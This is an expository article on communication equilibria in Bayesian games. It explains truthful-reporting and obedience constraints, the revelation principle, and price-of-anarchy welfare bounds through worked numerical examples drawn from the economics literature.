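# Communication equilibria in Bayesian games: truthful reporting constraints and the welfare they guarantee

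## Private information, mediators and the measurement of welfare

A Bayesian game models people who act at the same time, each knowing something the others do not. For example, two firms may set prices without knowing each other's costs. Such players often do worse than they could, partly because their interests conflict and partly because nobody can adapt their actions to facts that only someone else knows. A trusted mediator, which can be a person or a device, may help with both problems. Players report privately to the mediator and receive private advice, but they can lie in their reports or ignore the advice. The arrangement is a communication equilibrium when no player can gain by lying, disobeying or doing both. The question is how much welfare such an arrangement guarantees the players, and how much a good mediator could achieve for them.

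### Types, actions and strategies

Game theorists who modeled private information used to face an infinite regress of beliefs. Suppose firm 1 does not know firm 2's costs. Its best price depends on what it believes about those costs, on what it believes firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, on what it believes firm 2 believes firm 1 believes about firm 2's costs, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by adding a chance move at the start of the game. Chance draws every player's private circumstances from a probability distribution that all the players know, and each player sees only their own part of the draw, called their type. A type can include costs, tastes, resources, or what the player has learned about the others.

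The distribution is the prior, written ρ. There are n players, each player i has a type θ_i, and the type profile is θ = (θ_1, …, θ_n). The game runs as follows.

1. Chance draws θ from ρ, and each player i learns θ_i and nothing else.
2. Each player chooses an action a_i without seeing the other players' types.
3. Each player i receives a payoff v_i(θ; a), which may depend on everybody's types and everybody's actions.

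The prior is independent when ρ(θ) = ρ_1(θ_1) × … × ρ_n(θ_n), so that knowing your own type tells you nothing about anyone else's. (Commuters whose schedules all shift in the school holidays have correlated types, not independent ones.)

An action is what a player does. A strategy s_i is a plan that assigns an action s_i(θ_i) to every type θ_i the player might have. A player with three types and two actions has eight strategies but will take only one action. The distinction matters because recommending an action to a player is different from recommending a whole strategy.

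A profile of strategies is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium if no type of any player would rather do something else, given what that type believes about the others. Writing −i for everyone except i, the condition is

E[ v_i(θ; s_i(θ_i), s_−i(θ_−i)) | θ_i ] ≥ E[ v_i(θ; a_i, s_−i(θ_−i)) | θ_i ]

for every player i, type θ_i and alternative action a_i. Players may also randomise, as long as each does so independently of the rest.

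Suppose there are two volunteers and two tasks, sorting and driving. Either volunteer can sort. Each holds a driving licence with probability 2/3, independently of the other, and knows only whether they themselves hold one. A volunteer alone on a task gets a payoff of 1, and two volunteers on the same task get 1/2 each, so the payoffs always add up to the number of tasks that get done.

In one equilibrium, volunteer 1 drives whenever licensed and volunteer 2 always sorts, even when licensed. Volunteer 1 gets 1 by driving and would get 1/2 by sorting. A licensed volunteer 2 expects 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 from sorting and only 2/3 from driving, so neither gains by switching. Swapping the roles gives a second equilibrium. In a third, each licensed volunteer drives with probability 3/4. Each then drives half the time overall, and a licensed volunteer expects 3/4 from either task. The volunteers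 complete 5/3 tasks on average in each of the first two equilibria but only 3/2 in the third, because there they choose the same task more often.

### Advice that players want to follow

What a mediator adds is easiest to see in a game without types. Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, gives the example of a traffic signal that directs drivers on one road to proceed and drivers on the crossing road to stop. The signal cannot force drivers to comply, but they obey it because they do better by obeying when the cross traffic does too.

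Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. The numbers below come from Aumann's 1987 paper, *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, and describe the game of Chicken, in which each of two players wants to dare while the other yields. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
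| Row dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, the game has three Nash equilibria (profiles from which no player gains by deviating alone). In two of them, one player dares and the other yields. In the third, each player yields with probability 2/3 and gets 4⅔ on average.

Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells other than the crash, with probability 1/3 each, and tells each player only their own part. A player who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "yield", and so gets 7 by daring and 6 by yielding. A player who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "dare", so yielding gives an expected payoff of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and daring gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both players therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average, more than in the mixed equilibrium. The messages must be private because, if the mediator announced the whole draw, two players who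 heard "yield, yield" would each prefer to dare.

In general, let p(a) be the probability with which the mediator draws the action profile a, and u_i player i's payoff. The lottery p is a correlated equilibrium if

Σ p(a_i, a_−i) u_i(a_i, a_−i) ≥ Σ p(a_i, a_−i) u_i(b_i, a_−i)

for every player i, every recommended action a_i and every alternative b_i, where both sums run over the other players' actions a_−i. This is the obedience inequality. Each side is a conditional expected payoff, given the advice a_i, multiplied by the probability of receiving that advice. Since the inequalities are linear in p, finding the best or worst correlated equilibrium of a small game is a routine linear program.

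The mediator cannot force players to follow its advice. In *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, Forges and Ray (2024) work through a game of Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial's that illustrates how much this can lower payoffs. Its only correlated equilibrium gives each player 3. A lottery with equal chances of (3, 3), (7, 2) and (2, 7) would give each player 4 on average, but a player due to get 2 could get 4 by disobeying, so the lottery is not an equilibrium. If the players could commit to following the advice before hearing it, both would do so, because a player who declined while the other committed could expect at most 8/3.

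In John Duffy and Nick Feltovich's laboratory version of Chicken, subjects followed about 75% of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not. Forges and Ray caution that the possible reasons for such behaviour are hard to tell apart.

When players have types, it matters what the mediator knows. A mediator who only sends advice must choose it without knowing the types, and so can at most draw a strategy for each player, such as "drive if you have a licence" or "sort whatever happens". Play that such a draw can produce is called strategy-representable. This restriction limits how many tasks the volunteers can complete on average. Let x and y be the probabilities that volunteers 1 and 2 drive under a given pair of strategies. Neither can exceed 2/3, and the chance that the two end up on different tasks is x(1 − y) + y(1 − x), which is largest when one drives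 whenever possible and the other never does. They then complete 5/3 tasks on average. Tossing a coin to decide who plays which part is fairer but doesn't raise this average, because no lottery over pairs of strategies does better than the best pair in it.

A mediator who also receives reports can do better, because the advice can follow a type-wise distribution π, which gives a lottery over action profiles for each type profile. If exactly one volunteer reports a licence, that one drives; if both do, a coin toss decides who drives; if neither does, both sort. Two tasks get done unless neither volunteer has a licence, so the average is 2 − 1/9 = 17/9. Licensed volunteers who tell the truth always have a task to themselves, so they have nothing to gain by lying. An unlicensed volunteer who claims a licence will sometimes send the other one to the sorting table and end up sharing it. Truthful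 reporting therefore requires no loss of welfare in this game, but in other games the mediator may have to give up some welfare to remove the incentive to lie.

Forges and Ray point out that a mediator who only gives advice need not literally exist, since any outside event that each player partly observes can serve the same purpose. A mediator who takes in reports, by contrast, has to act on them. Some models go further and assume that the mediator already knows the players' types. Players then cannot lie about their types, so only the obedience constraint remains. Type-wise distributions that satisfy this weaker requirement are called Bayesian solutions.

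### The yardstick

Let W(θ; a) be the welfare of the players at types θ and actions a, typically the sum of their payoffs. The expected welfare of a type-wise distribution π averages over the draw of types and then over the mediator's lottery: E_θ∼ρ E_a∼π(θ) [W(θ; a)]. For a profile of strategies, s(θ) takes the place of the lottery. Fujii (2025), in *The power of mediators*, divides this by the benchmark

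OPT = E_θ∼ρ [ max_a W(θ; a) ].

The price of anarchy of a class of equilibria is the expected welfare of its worst equilibrium divided by OPT, and the price of stability is the expected welfare of its best equilibrium divided by OPT. Both are at most 1, and higher is better. For the volunteers, OPT is 17/9, so the price of anarchy for Bayes–Nash equilibria is (3/2)/(17/9) = 27/34, about 0.79, and the price of stability is (5/3)/(17/9) = 15/17, about 0.88.

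The maximum in OPT is *inside* the expectation, so the best action profile can change with every type profile, as if someone who saw all the types chose all the actions. No player has that information. Even two perfectly public-spirited volunteers could achieve at most 5/3 by acting on their own types alone, because neither knows whether the other can drive. The ratio of 15/17 therefore reflects missing information, not selfishness. Selfish play can lower welfare further, as in the third equilibrium, which loses another 1/6 of a task. A price of anarchy below 1 combines the two losses, so it is easy to blame incentives for all of it. Fujii isolates the loss from ignorance with the strategy representability gap, which is the best welfare when each action depends only on the player's own type, divided by OPT.

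Guarantees for Bayes–Nash equilibria are possible even against this strict benchmark. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) shows that, in a broad class called smooth games, bounds proved for commonly known types also hold, without any loss, for Bayes–Nash equilibria when types are drawn independently. There is no such general theorem for correlated types.

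A mediator enlarges the set of equilibria, which can make the best equilibrium better and the worst one worse. In Chicken the highest total payoff is 12. The Nash equilibria give totals from 9 to 9⅓, so the price of anarchy is 0.75 and the price of stability about 0.78. The best correlated equilibrium recommends "yield, yield" half the time and each one-sided outcome a quarter of the time, for a total of 10.5 and a price of stability of 0.875. But a mediator could also recommend each one-sided outcome with probability 2/5 and the crash with probability 1/5. A player who hears "dare" is then exactly indifferent, one who hears "yield" strictly prefers to obey, and the total drops to 7.2. The price of anarchy for correlated equilibria is therefore 0.6, lower than for Nash equilibria. The price of anarchy can be read as the share of the highest total that is guaranteed even with a malicious or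 careless mediator, and the price of stability as the largest share a benevolent one can achieve.

The ratio can be inverted in the original papers. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999), which started this line of work, uses costs instead of payoffs and divides the equilibrium's cost by the optimal cost, so the ratio is at least 1 and lower is better. In its simplest case, two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links, chosen at random. They choose the same link half the time, so the expected load on the busier link is 3/2, where a planner would get 1, and the ratio is 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou called this the "coordination ratio" in 1999 and the "price of anarchy" in the journal version (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009).

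*The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, also measures costs. In one example, k users who want the same connection can use either a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k, and the users of each link split its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1, and a user who switched alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so nobody gains by switching. The price of anarchy is therefore k. In the best equilibrium everyone uses the cheap link, so the price of stability is 1. If the ratio were inverted, dividing the optimal cost by the equilibrium cost, the price of anarchy would be 1/k. A guarantee on the worst equilibrium would then be a lower bound on the ratio instead of an upper bound, as it is in the cost papers.

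## A two-player game in which one player's report guides the other

The volunteers had no reason to lie to their mediator, but players in other games do, and the mediator must then give advice that ensures no player can gain by lying. The effect of this restriction is easiest to see in a game where only one player has information to report and only the other makes a decision.

Two places, East and West, are worth 1 each. Player B's type is East or West with equal probability and determines where B goes. Player A has no private information and may go to either place. A has priority, so A always gets 1, while B gets 1 if alone and 0 if A is there too. Welfare is therefore the number of places visited, which is 2 if the players go to different places and 1 if they don't. Someone who saw B's type and directed A could always send A to the other place, so OPT is 2.

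The game is only an illustration. It is a simplified two-player version of a many-player example in *The power of mediators*, where Fujii observes that a low-priority player with no choice of action could still gain by lying.

Without a mediator, B will be at the same place as A half the time, whether A goes East, goes West or tosses a coin. Every strategy profile therefore gives an expected welfare of 1.5, and so does every lottery over strategy profiles.

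### When B tells the truth

Now a mediator asks B for a report and then privately advises A. Let p be the probability that the mediator advises A to go East after B reports "East", and q the same probability after B reports "West". Since B has only one possible action for each type, p and q describe every type-wise distribution in the game.

A gets 1 anywhere and so is willing to follow any advice. That leaves B's report.

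- If B's type is East, B gets 1 when A goes West. This happens with probability 1 − p after an honest report and 1 − q after a lie, so B is honest if 1 − p ≥ 1 − q, which means p ≤ q.
- If B's type is West, B gets 1 when A goes East. This happens with probability q after an honest report and p after a lie, so B is honest if q ≥ p, which is the same condition.

In words, A must be at least as likely to go East when B says "West" as when B says "East". As for welfare, A and B collide with probability p when B's type is East and 1 − q when it is West, and each collision costs 1. Expected welfare is

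2 − ½p − ½(1 − q) = (3 + q − p)/2.

| What the mediator does | p | q | Payoff of B if East, if West | Welfare | Is B honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends A away from B | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Always sends A East | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Tosses a coin | ½ | ½ | ½, ½ | 1.5 | Yes |
| Sends A after B | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | No |

Communication equilibria require p ≤ q, so they yield welfare between 1.5 and 2. Bayesian solutions, where B cannot lie, allow any p and q and yield welfare between 1 and 2. The price of stability is 1 for both, but the price of anarchy is 3/4 for communication equilibria and 1/2 for Bayesian solutions.

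In the last row of the table, a malicious mediator tries to send A after B. This fails if B can lie, because B will say "West" when going East and "East" when going West. A then always goes where B does not, and welfare is 2, as if B had reported honestly to the mediator in the first row. The revelation principle extends this observation to any exchange of messages. The most damage a mediator can do here is to ignore B's report, unless the mediator can see B's type.

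The floor of 1.5 depends on B's types being equally likely. Suppose instead that B's type is East with probability 0.9. The honesty condition is still p ≤ q, because B already knows the type when reporting. But a mediator who always sends A East causes a collision nine times in ten, and welfare falls to 1.1. As the probability of East approaches 1, welfare in this equilibrium approaches 1, which is half of OPT. Half of OPT is also the floor for a broad class of resource-sharing games with independent types.

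A's indifference matters even more. If A gets a tiny bonus for being in the same place as B, A will follow the advice "East" only if B is at least as likely to be in the East as in the West, which requires p ≥ q. The advice "West" requires the same. Honesty still requires p ≤ q, so both conditions hold only if p = q. The mediator then cannot make useful use of B's report, and welfare, excluding the bonus, stays at 1.5. If A instead gets a tiny bonus for being alone, obedience and honesty both require p ≤ q, and the mediator can reach 2 again.

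The same kind of clash can arise between firms. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study firms that sell similar products, set their own prices and know only their own costs. A firm with higher costs wants to charge more, and each firm wants to charge more when its rivals do. If all the firms follow the mediator's advice, a firm that reports higher costs must, on the whole, face rivals who charge more. But low-cost firms gain the most from rivals' high prices, since they earn more on each customer who switches to them, so they are the most tempted to claim high costs. In their model, which has linear demand and independent costs, the only communication equilibrium is the outcome the firms would reach without a mediator.

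### The general condition

For a game with any number of players, types and actions, take a player i whose true type is θ_i. This player might report some other type θ_i′ and then, on hearing the advice a_i, do φ(a_i) instead. The map φ is a complete plan of disobedience that assigns an action to each piece of advice the player might hear. (A player who always obeys uses φ(a_i) = a_i.) A type-wise distribution π is a communication equilibrium if

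E_θ₋ᵢ|θᵢ E_a∼π(θ_i, θ_−i) [ v_i(θ; a) ] ≥ E_θ₋ᵢ|θᵢ E_a∼π(θ_i′, θ_−i) [ v_i(θ; φ(a_i), a_−i) ]

for every player i, every pair of types θ_i and θ_i′, and every map φ.

The left side is the player's expected payoff from reporting honestly and obeying the advice. On the right side, the false type appears only in the lottery from which the mediator draws the advice. The payoff v_i still depends on the true types, and the player's beliefs about the others still depend on the true θ_i, because a lie changes only what the mediator is told. The other players report honestly and obey on both sides, as in any equilibrium condition.

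In the East–West game, when a B of type East considers reporting "West", the left side of the constraint is 1 − p and the right side is 1 − q. A B who misreports this way must also disobey the mediator, who advises a player who has reported "West" to go West. A B of type East cannot go West, so φ must map "go West" to going East.

Roger Myerson introduced these equilibria in 1982 under the name "coordination mechanisms". *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* compares them with the mechanisms that economists design for auctions and public decisions. Players must want to report honestly in both cases, but Fujii points out that in auctions and public decisions the mechanism then imposes the outcome, so players have no advice to disobey.

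In the version of communication equilibrium used in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022), players can send an empty message as well as a false report, and neither may be profitable in equilibrium. The mediator can treat silence as a particular report, such as "East", so that B gains nothing from silence that B couldn't get by reporting "East".

Contradictory reports are harder to deal with. If two types can never occur together, a mediator who hears both knows that somebody has lied but may not know who, and π must still specify what happens next. Milchtaich (2013), in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*, discusses an example of Gerardi's in which players 1 and 2 have two types each, one pair of types never occurs, and only player 3 has a choice of action. The mediator is supposed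 to recommend one definite action for each pair that can occur, but players 1 and 2 will report honestly only if the mediator randomises when they report the impossible pair.

### Lying and disobeying together

A player who cannot gain by lying and then obeying, or by reporting honestly and then disobeying, may still gain by lying and then disobeying, because the lie can get the player advice that is worth disobeying. The equilibrium conditions must therefore rule out this combination too.

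Change the East–West game so that B can go anywhere. B is now either sociable, and gets 1 for being where A is, or solitary, and gets 1 for being where A isn't. B gets 0 at the wrong place, and either type can stay at home for 0.6. A still gets 1 everywhere. The mediator tosses a coin to send A East or West, tells a solitary B to go to the other place, and tells a sociable B to stay at home. The solitary B gets 1 and can't do better. The sociable B has these options:

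| | Obeys | Disobeys in the best way |
|---|---|---|
| Reports "sociable" | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reports "solitary" | 0 | 1 |

An honest B who disobeys has to guess where A is and is right half the time. A liar who obeys goes to the one place where A is certain not to be. Neither is better than staying at home. But a liar who hears "go East" can infer that A is in the West, go there, and get 1. The mediator's plan passes both separate tests and fails as soon as B combines the two deviations. (A sensible mediator would simply tell the sociable B where A is, which gives both types 1 and removes any reason to lie.)

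Fujii notes that a 2022 paper by Mansour and colleagues defines an equilibrium for two-player Bayesian games that rules out gains from swapping types alone or actions alone, but not from swapping both together. According to Fujii, this makes the constraints too weak for a communication equilibrium.

In Dai and Merotto's pricing games, a firm that lies always does best to disobey afterwards, so the combination does not depend on a contrived mediator. When costs are private, a firm's best price rises by half of any increase in its own cost. If a firm understates its cost by 4, the mediator will recommend a price suited to the lower cost, and the firm's best response is to charge 2 more than that. Charging the extra 2 raises its profit by ½ × 2² = 2 compared with obeying. A test that considered only lies followed by obedience would understate the value of this lie by that amount.

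A player in these games may lie for two reasons: to change what the other players do on average, or to learn more about what they will do. In the original East–West game, B lies only to change A's behaviour, since B has no decision for which information would be useful. The sociable B lies only to gain information, because A goes East half the time whatever B reports. A mediator can sometimes use one motive to offset the other, by giving more informative advice to players whose honest reports lead their rivals to act less favourably towards them.

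### Why the equilibria form a polytope

The general condition is a finite list of inequalities that are linear in π. The list can be long, because φ ranges over every possible plan of disobedience, and a player with four actions has 4⁴ = 256 such plans for each pair of true and reported types. The unknowns are the probabilities π(θ; a), one for each combination of a type profile and an action profile. Each side of an inequality multiplies these probabilities by fixed numbers and adds up the results. The numbers are fixed because the prior and the payoffs are given, and a particular lie with a particular φ only determines which payoff goes with which probability. Each lottery's probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1.

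Such a list defines a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. In the East–West game, the pairs (p, q) fill a square, and the honesty condition p ≤ q cuts it along the diagonal. The communication equilibria form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), where welfare is 1.5, 1.5 and 2 respectively. The points on the diagonal, where p = q, are the strategies A can use without hearing from B.

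Because the set of communication equilibria is convex, a mediator can secretly toss a coin to choose between two of them, and the result is another communication equilibrium. The set of Bayes–Nash equilibria need not be convex. In two of the volunteers' equilibria, one volunteer drives whenever licensed and the other never does. If each licensed volunteer instead drives half the time, independently of the other, the expected payoff is 5/6 from driving and 2/3 from sorting, so driving half the time is not a best response.

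The polytope of communication equilibria is never empty in a finite game, because every Bayes–Nash equilibrium gives a point in it. Given such an equilibrium, the mediator asks each player for their type and recommends the action that their equilibrium strategy assigns to that type. A lie then doesn't change the other players' recommendations and gives the liar no new information.

As with correlated equilibria, a linear program can find the best and worst communication equilibria, which lie at corners of the polytope because expected welfare is also linear in π. Gan, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems*, make the same point about Myerson's original problem, where a principal coordinates agents whose types and actions are both hidden. After a given lie, the best plan of disobedience picks the best action for each piece of advice, so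 instead of listing every plan, the program can use one extra variable per piece of advice to represent the most the liar could then get. With three types and four actions, this replaces 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 inequalities per player with 153.

The number of players is a more serious obstacle. If ten players each have two types and two actions, there are 2¹⁰ type profiles and 2¹⁰ action profiles, so π consists of 1,048,576 probabilities.

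### Bayesian solutions

A Bayesian solution must satisfy the same inequality for every map φ, but only for θ_i′ = θ_i. Every communication equilibrium is therefore a Bayesian solution. The converse fails in the East–West game, where the Bayesian solutions fill the whole square, including the corner (1, 0) where the mediator always sends A after B.

Dropping the false reports also simplifies the condition. With honest reports on both sides, the inequality splits into a separate one for each piece of advice, comparing the recommended action with one alternative at a time, as in a correlated equilibrium without types. The inequality for a lie can't be split this way, because a liar may hear advice that an honest player of the same type would never hear, and that advice has no honest payoff to compare against. The test therefore has to compare the liar's total expected payoff with the honest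 player's total.

Dai and Merotto call these outcomes Bayes correlated equilibria and use them as the benchmark for a mediator who can verify reports. Milchtaich instead uses "correlated equilibrium" when messages depend on true types and "communication equilibrium" when they depend on reported ones. Messages can reflect true types without anyone verifying a report if the sender observes something that also affects the types. For example, recent weather at sea affects each trawler's catch, so an adviser who has followed the weather knows something about the catch before any crew reports it.

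## Reducing any mediated exchange to honest reports and obeyed advice

The mediators so far have asked players for their types and recommended actions. A mediator could also ask vague questions, reply in code, or shuttle between the players for days, and each procedure creates a new game with its own equilibria. By the revelation principle, whatever players can bring about in an equilibrium of any such procedure, they can also bring about by reporting their types honestly to a mediator and obeying its advice. A welfare guarantee for communication equilibria therefore applies to the equilibria of all these procedures.

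Several economists independently found versions of the principle in the 1970s, as Myerson (2007) recounts in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. Myerson's 1982 version was the first to cover hidden types and hidden actions together.

### Letting the mediator do the lying

Françoise Forges's 1986 formulation starts from an arbitrary device, which *Communication Equilibria and Bounded Rationality* (Vellodi, 2010) sets out in full. Each player i sends the device an input x_i. The device draws a private reply m_i for each player from a fixed rule D(m | x), and then the players act. A player's strategy consists of a reporting rule r_i, which picks an input for each type, and a reading rule d_i, which turns the player's type and the reply into an action. The inputs don't have to be types, nor the replies actions. Vellodi gives the example of a traffic light whose three colours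 drivers must interpret for themselves.

Take any equilibrium of the game that such a device creates. A mediator can reproduce its outcome as follows.

1. The mediator asks each player privately for their type and hears θ_i.
2. The mediator works out the input r_i(θ_i) that this type would have sent, even if that input is a lie.
3. The mediator feeds all the inputs into a copy of the device and gets the replies m.
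4. The mediator works out the action d_i(θ_i, m_i) that the player would have taken and recommends it to that player alone.

If the original strategies are randomized, the mediator does the randomizing. When everyone is honest and obedient, each type profile leads to the same distribution over actions as before. We write π for the map from type profiles to these distributions.

Suppose a player of type θ_i reports θ_i′ instead, and plays φ(a_i) when advised to play a_i. The mediator feeds r_i(θ_i′) into the copy, gets the reply m_i and recommends d_i(θ_i′, m_i), so the player plays φ(d_i(θ_i′, m_i)). With the original device, the player could have sent r_i(θ_i′) and played that same action after each reply m_i. The other players behave identically in both cases, so the payoff is the same. If this deviation were profitable under the new mediator, it would also have been profitable with the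 original device, and the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. As Myerson puts it, "nobody can gain by lying to himself or disobeying his own optimal strategy". So π satisfies the constraint for every lie and every plan of disobedience, which makes it a communication equilibrium.

The converse needs no proof, because a mediator who asks for types and recommends actions is one of the possible devices. The argument does not depend on the prior, so it holds for both correlated and independent types.

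The East–West game, in which B wants to be alone and A is happy anywhere, shows the simulation at work. Suppose B can name the place B will not visit, or stay silent, and A then sees a coloured light. The device is a little unreliable:

| B's message | Chance of green | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|
| "Not East" | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| "Not West" | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Silence | 0 | 1 |

In one equilibrium, A goes East on green and West on red. If B's type is East, B stays silent, which sends A West for certain. Telling the truth ("not West") would send A West only three times in four. If B's type is West, B says "not East" and gets 3/4. In the earlier notation, p and q are the chances that A goes East when B's type is East and West, respectively. Here p = 0 and q = 3/4, and welfare is (3 + 3/4)/2 = 1.875.

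A is indifferent and could also read the colours the other way round. Then a B of type West stays silent, and a B of type East falsely says "not East". This second equilibrium has p = 1/4 and q = 1, and welfare is again 1.875.

To replace the second equilibrium with honest reports, the mediator asks B for B's type. If B says "East", the mediator enters B's old lie into a copy of the device, which shows green three times in four, and translates green into "go West" for A. B therefore no longer needs to lie. The direct version can remove ways of deviating but never adds any. If a B of type East now reports "West", A is sent East for certain and B gets 0, the same as from silence with the original device. The message "not West", which would have earned B 1/4, is no longer available.

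No other device can reduce welfare in this game below the earlier minimum of 1.5, because a B of type East can always choose the message least likely to send A East, and a B of type West can always choose the message most likely to send A East.

### Advising and imposing

Economists call the difficulty of getting honest reports "adverse selection" and the difficulty of getting people to act as agreed "moral hazard". Myerson's 1982 model includes both, and the principal (an employer, say) also controls some decisions directly, such as pay. In *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, Myerson notes that more familiar problems are special cases of this model. If there are no types or enforceable decisions, the incentive-compatible plans are Aumann's correlated equilibria. If there are no private actions, the model becomes a problem of collective choice, where people report their preferences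 and somebody else decides. The Bayesian games here are the case with no enforceable decisions, so the mediator can only give advice.

Many textbook proofs of the revelation principle cover only collective choice. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, for example, prove that honest reporting is optimal when the mechanism selects the outcome, and mention that Myerson's more general version also lets agents take actions. The collective-choice proof uses the same simulation but stops once the mediator has computed the outcome.

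In the version of the East–West game where A gets a tiny bonus for joining B, a mediator who can only advise cannot raise welfare above 1.5. A mechanism that could choose A's location would only have to satisfy B's honesty condition, p ≤ q, so it could send A away from B every time and achieve a welfare of 2. Bounds from auction theory therefore do not automatically carry over to mediated games.

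### What a welfare proof gains

As Gerardi (2002) stresses in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*, the principle reduces the infinitely many ways to exchange messages to one finite list of linear inequalities. A proof that every π satisfying those inequalities achieves at least half of OPT would therefore show, without analyzing any particular procedure, that no procedure has an equilibrium that does worse than half.

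The same reduction can prove impossibility results. In an example from Myerson's Nobel lecture, a seller values an object at 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at 20 or 100, with each combination equally likely. Trade is worthwhile unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. A mediator might suggest splitting the difference between the reported values. But a seller with value 0 would then expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 50 = 30 from reporting honestly and ½ × 90 = 45 from claiming a value of 80.

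By the revelation principle, we can determine whether another way of bargaining could secure every worthwhile trade by checking whether any prices would do so while keeping both sides honest.

- A seller with value 80 needs a price of at least 80, and a buyer with value 20 will pay at most 20.
- A seller with value 0 sells for at most 20 to one kind of buyer and at some price P to the other. Claiming a value of 80 would bring at least 80 from the second kind and nothing from the first. Honesty therefore requires 20 + P ≥ 80, so P is at least 60.
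- The same calculation for a buyer with value 100 shows that P is at most 40.

No price meets both conditions, so haggling, sealed offers and brokers must all miss some worthwhile trades. Myerson's best symmetric plan still misses one with probability 1/12. It sets P at 50, and when only one trader has an extreme value (0 for the seller, 100 for the buyer), it lets them trade with probability 5/6 at a price that leaves that trader a profit of 20. A seller with value 0 then expects a profit of 33⅓ whether they report honestly or lie.

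This plan also shows why the reports must be confidential. A seller with value 0 who learned before reporting that the buyer had reported 100 could get 50 by being honest, but 5/6 × 80 = 66⅔ by claiming a value of 80.

### Other equilibria of the same device

The principle guarantees that honesty and obedience form an equilibrium of the direct version, but there may be others. Suppose the East–West mediator always advises A to avoid the place B has reported. If B reports honestly and A obeys, welfare is 2. But A could also ignore the advice and always go East, leaving B no reason to prefer one report to another. This is also an equilibrium, with welfare of 1.5.

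Hammond (1993), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, complains that people often misread the principle on this point and that the honest equilibrium isn't always the most plausible one. In a 1984 example by Joel Demski and David Sappington, a principal deals with two agents who know something about each other, and both agents can do better by moving together to an untruthful equilibrium. Designers who worry about this look for "full implementation", which requires every equilibrium of the device to produce an acceptable outcome.

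The players may settle on a different equilibrium of a device than the one intended. This does not affect the price of anarchy. When A ignores the advice, the outcome is the same as if an honest mediator always told A to go East, and the worst communication equilibrium is at least as bad as that. The price of stability is less robust because it measures what a well-chosen device makes possible, which the players may not reach.

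The proof also assumes that any type can send any input. If volunteers can prove that they hold a driving licence by showing it, an unlicensed volunteer cannot copy them. A false claim to hold a licence in the direct version may therefore have had no counterpart in the original. Hard evidence like this is one of several settings where the revelation principle can fail. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2019 draft) also lists competing principals, principals who cannot commit to a rule, and limits on computation.

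### Threats that nobody would carry out

In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, a player can plan to do something self-destructive in a situation that never arises, and that threat may keep another player honest. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, rules out such plans. It requires players to act sensibly even after surprises, based on beliefs that small mistakes by others could explain.

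The stricter requirement changes nothing if every type profile has positive probability. Gerardi and Myerson (2005), in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication*, explain that any advice an honest player can hear then fits some possible combination of the others' types, so it is never a surprise and the ordinary constraints already make obedience optimal.

When some type profiles are impossible, communication equilibria can depend on threats that are not credible. In Gerardi and Myerson's first example, player 1 chooses a, b or c, and player 2 has information but takes no action. Player 1's type is t₁ or v₁, and player 2's is t₂ or v₂. The pair (v₁, v₂) never occurs, and the other three are equally likely. Player 1's payoff is listed first in each payoff pair.

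| Types | a | b | c | Mediator's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁, t₂ | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 2 | a |
| t₁, v₂ | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 | c |
| v₁, t₂ | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | b |
| v₁, v₂ | never occurs | never occurs | never occurs | a |

The advice always gives player 1 a payoff of 1. Only player 2 of type t₂ has a reason to lie, since this player wants player 1 to choose c. Reporting honestly gives this player 0 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 1/2. Claiming to be v₂ gives 2 if player 1's type is t₁. But if it is v₁, the mediator receives the impossible pair of reports (v₁, v₂) and recommends a, which gives player 2 a payoff of −1. The average is again 1/2, so this player gains nothing by lying.

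But a player 1 of type v₁ would never choose a. This player knows that player 2 must be t₂, so b gives 1 and a gives −1. Once everyone expects b instead, the lie gives player 2 (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2, so player 2 tells it. Gerardi and Myerson show that no exchange of messages helps in this game if the players are sequentially rational, because player 2 will always say whatever makes c most likely. Player 1's best average payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

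The second example is a more serious problem for the revelation principle. After an impossible pair of reports, the mediator must recommend "a" half the time and "b" half the time, and player 1 must obey both recommendations. Obeying "a" makes sense only if player 1 thinks one particular type of player 2 has a probability between 2/3 and 8/9, and obeying "b" only if that probability is between 1/9 and 1/3. In the direct version, where players report only their types, player 1 must hold the same belief after either recommendation and so will disobey one of them. The outcome becomes achievable if player 2 has two extra messages besides the names of the three types, because player 1's beliefs can then differ between the two recommendations.

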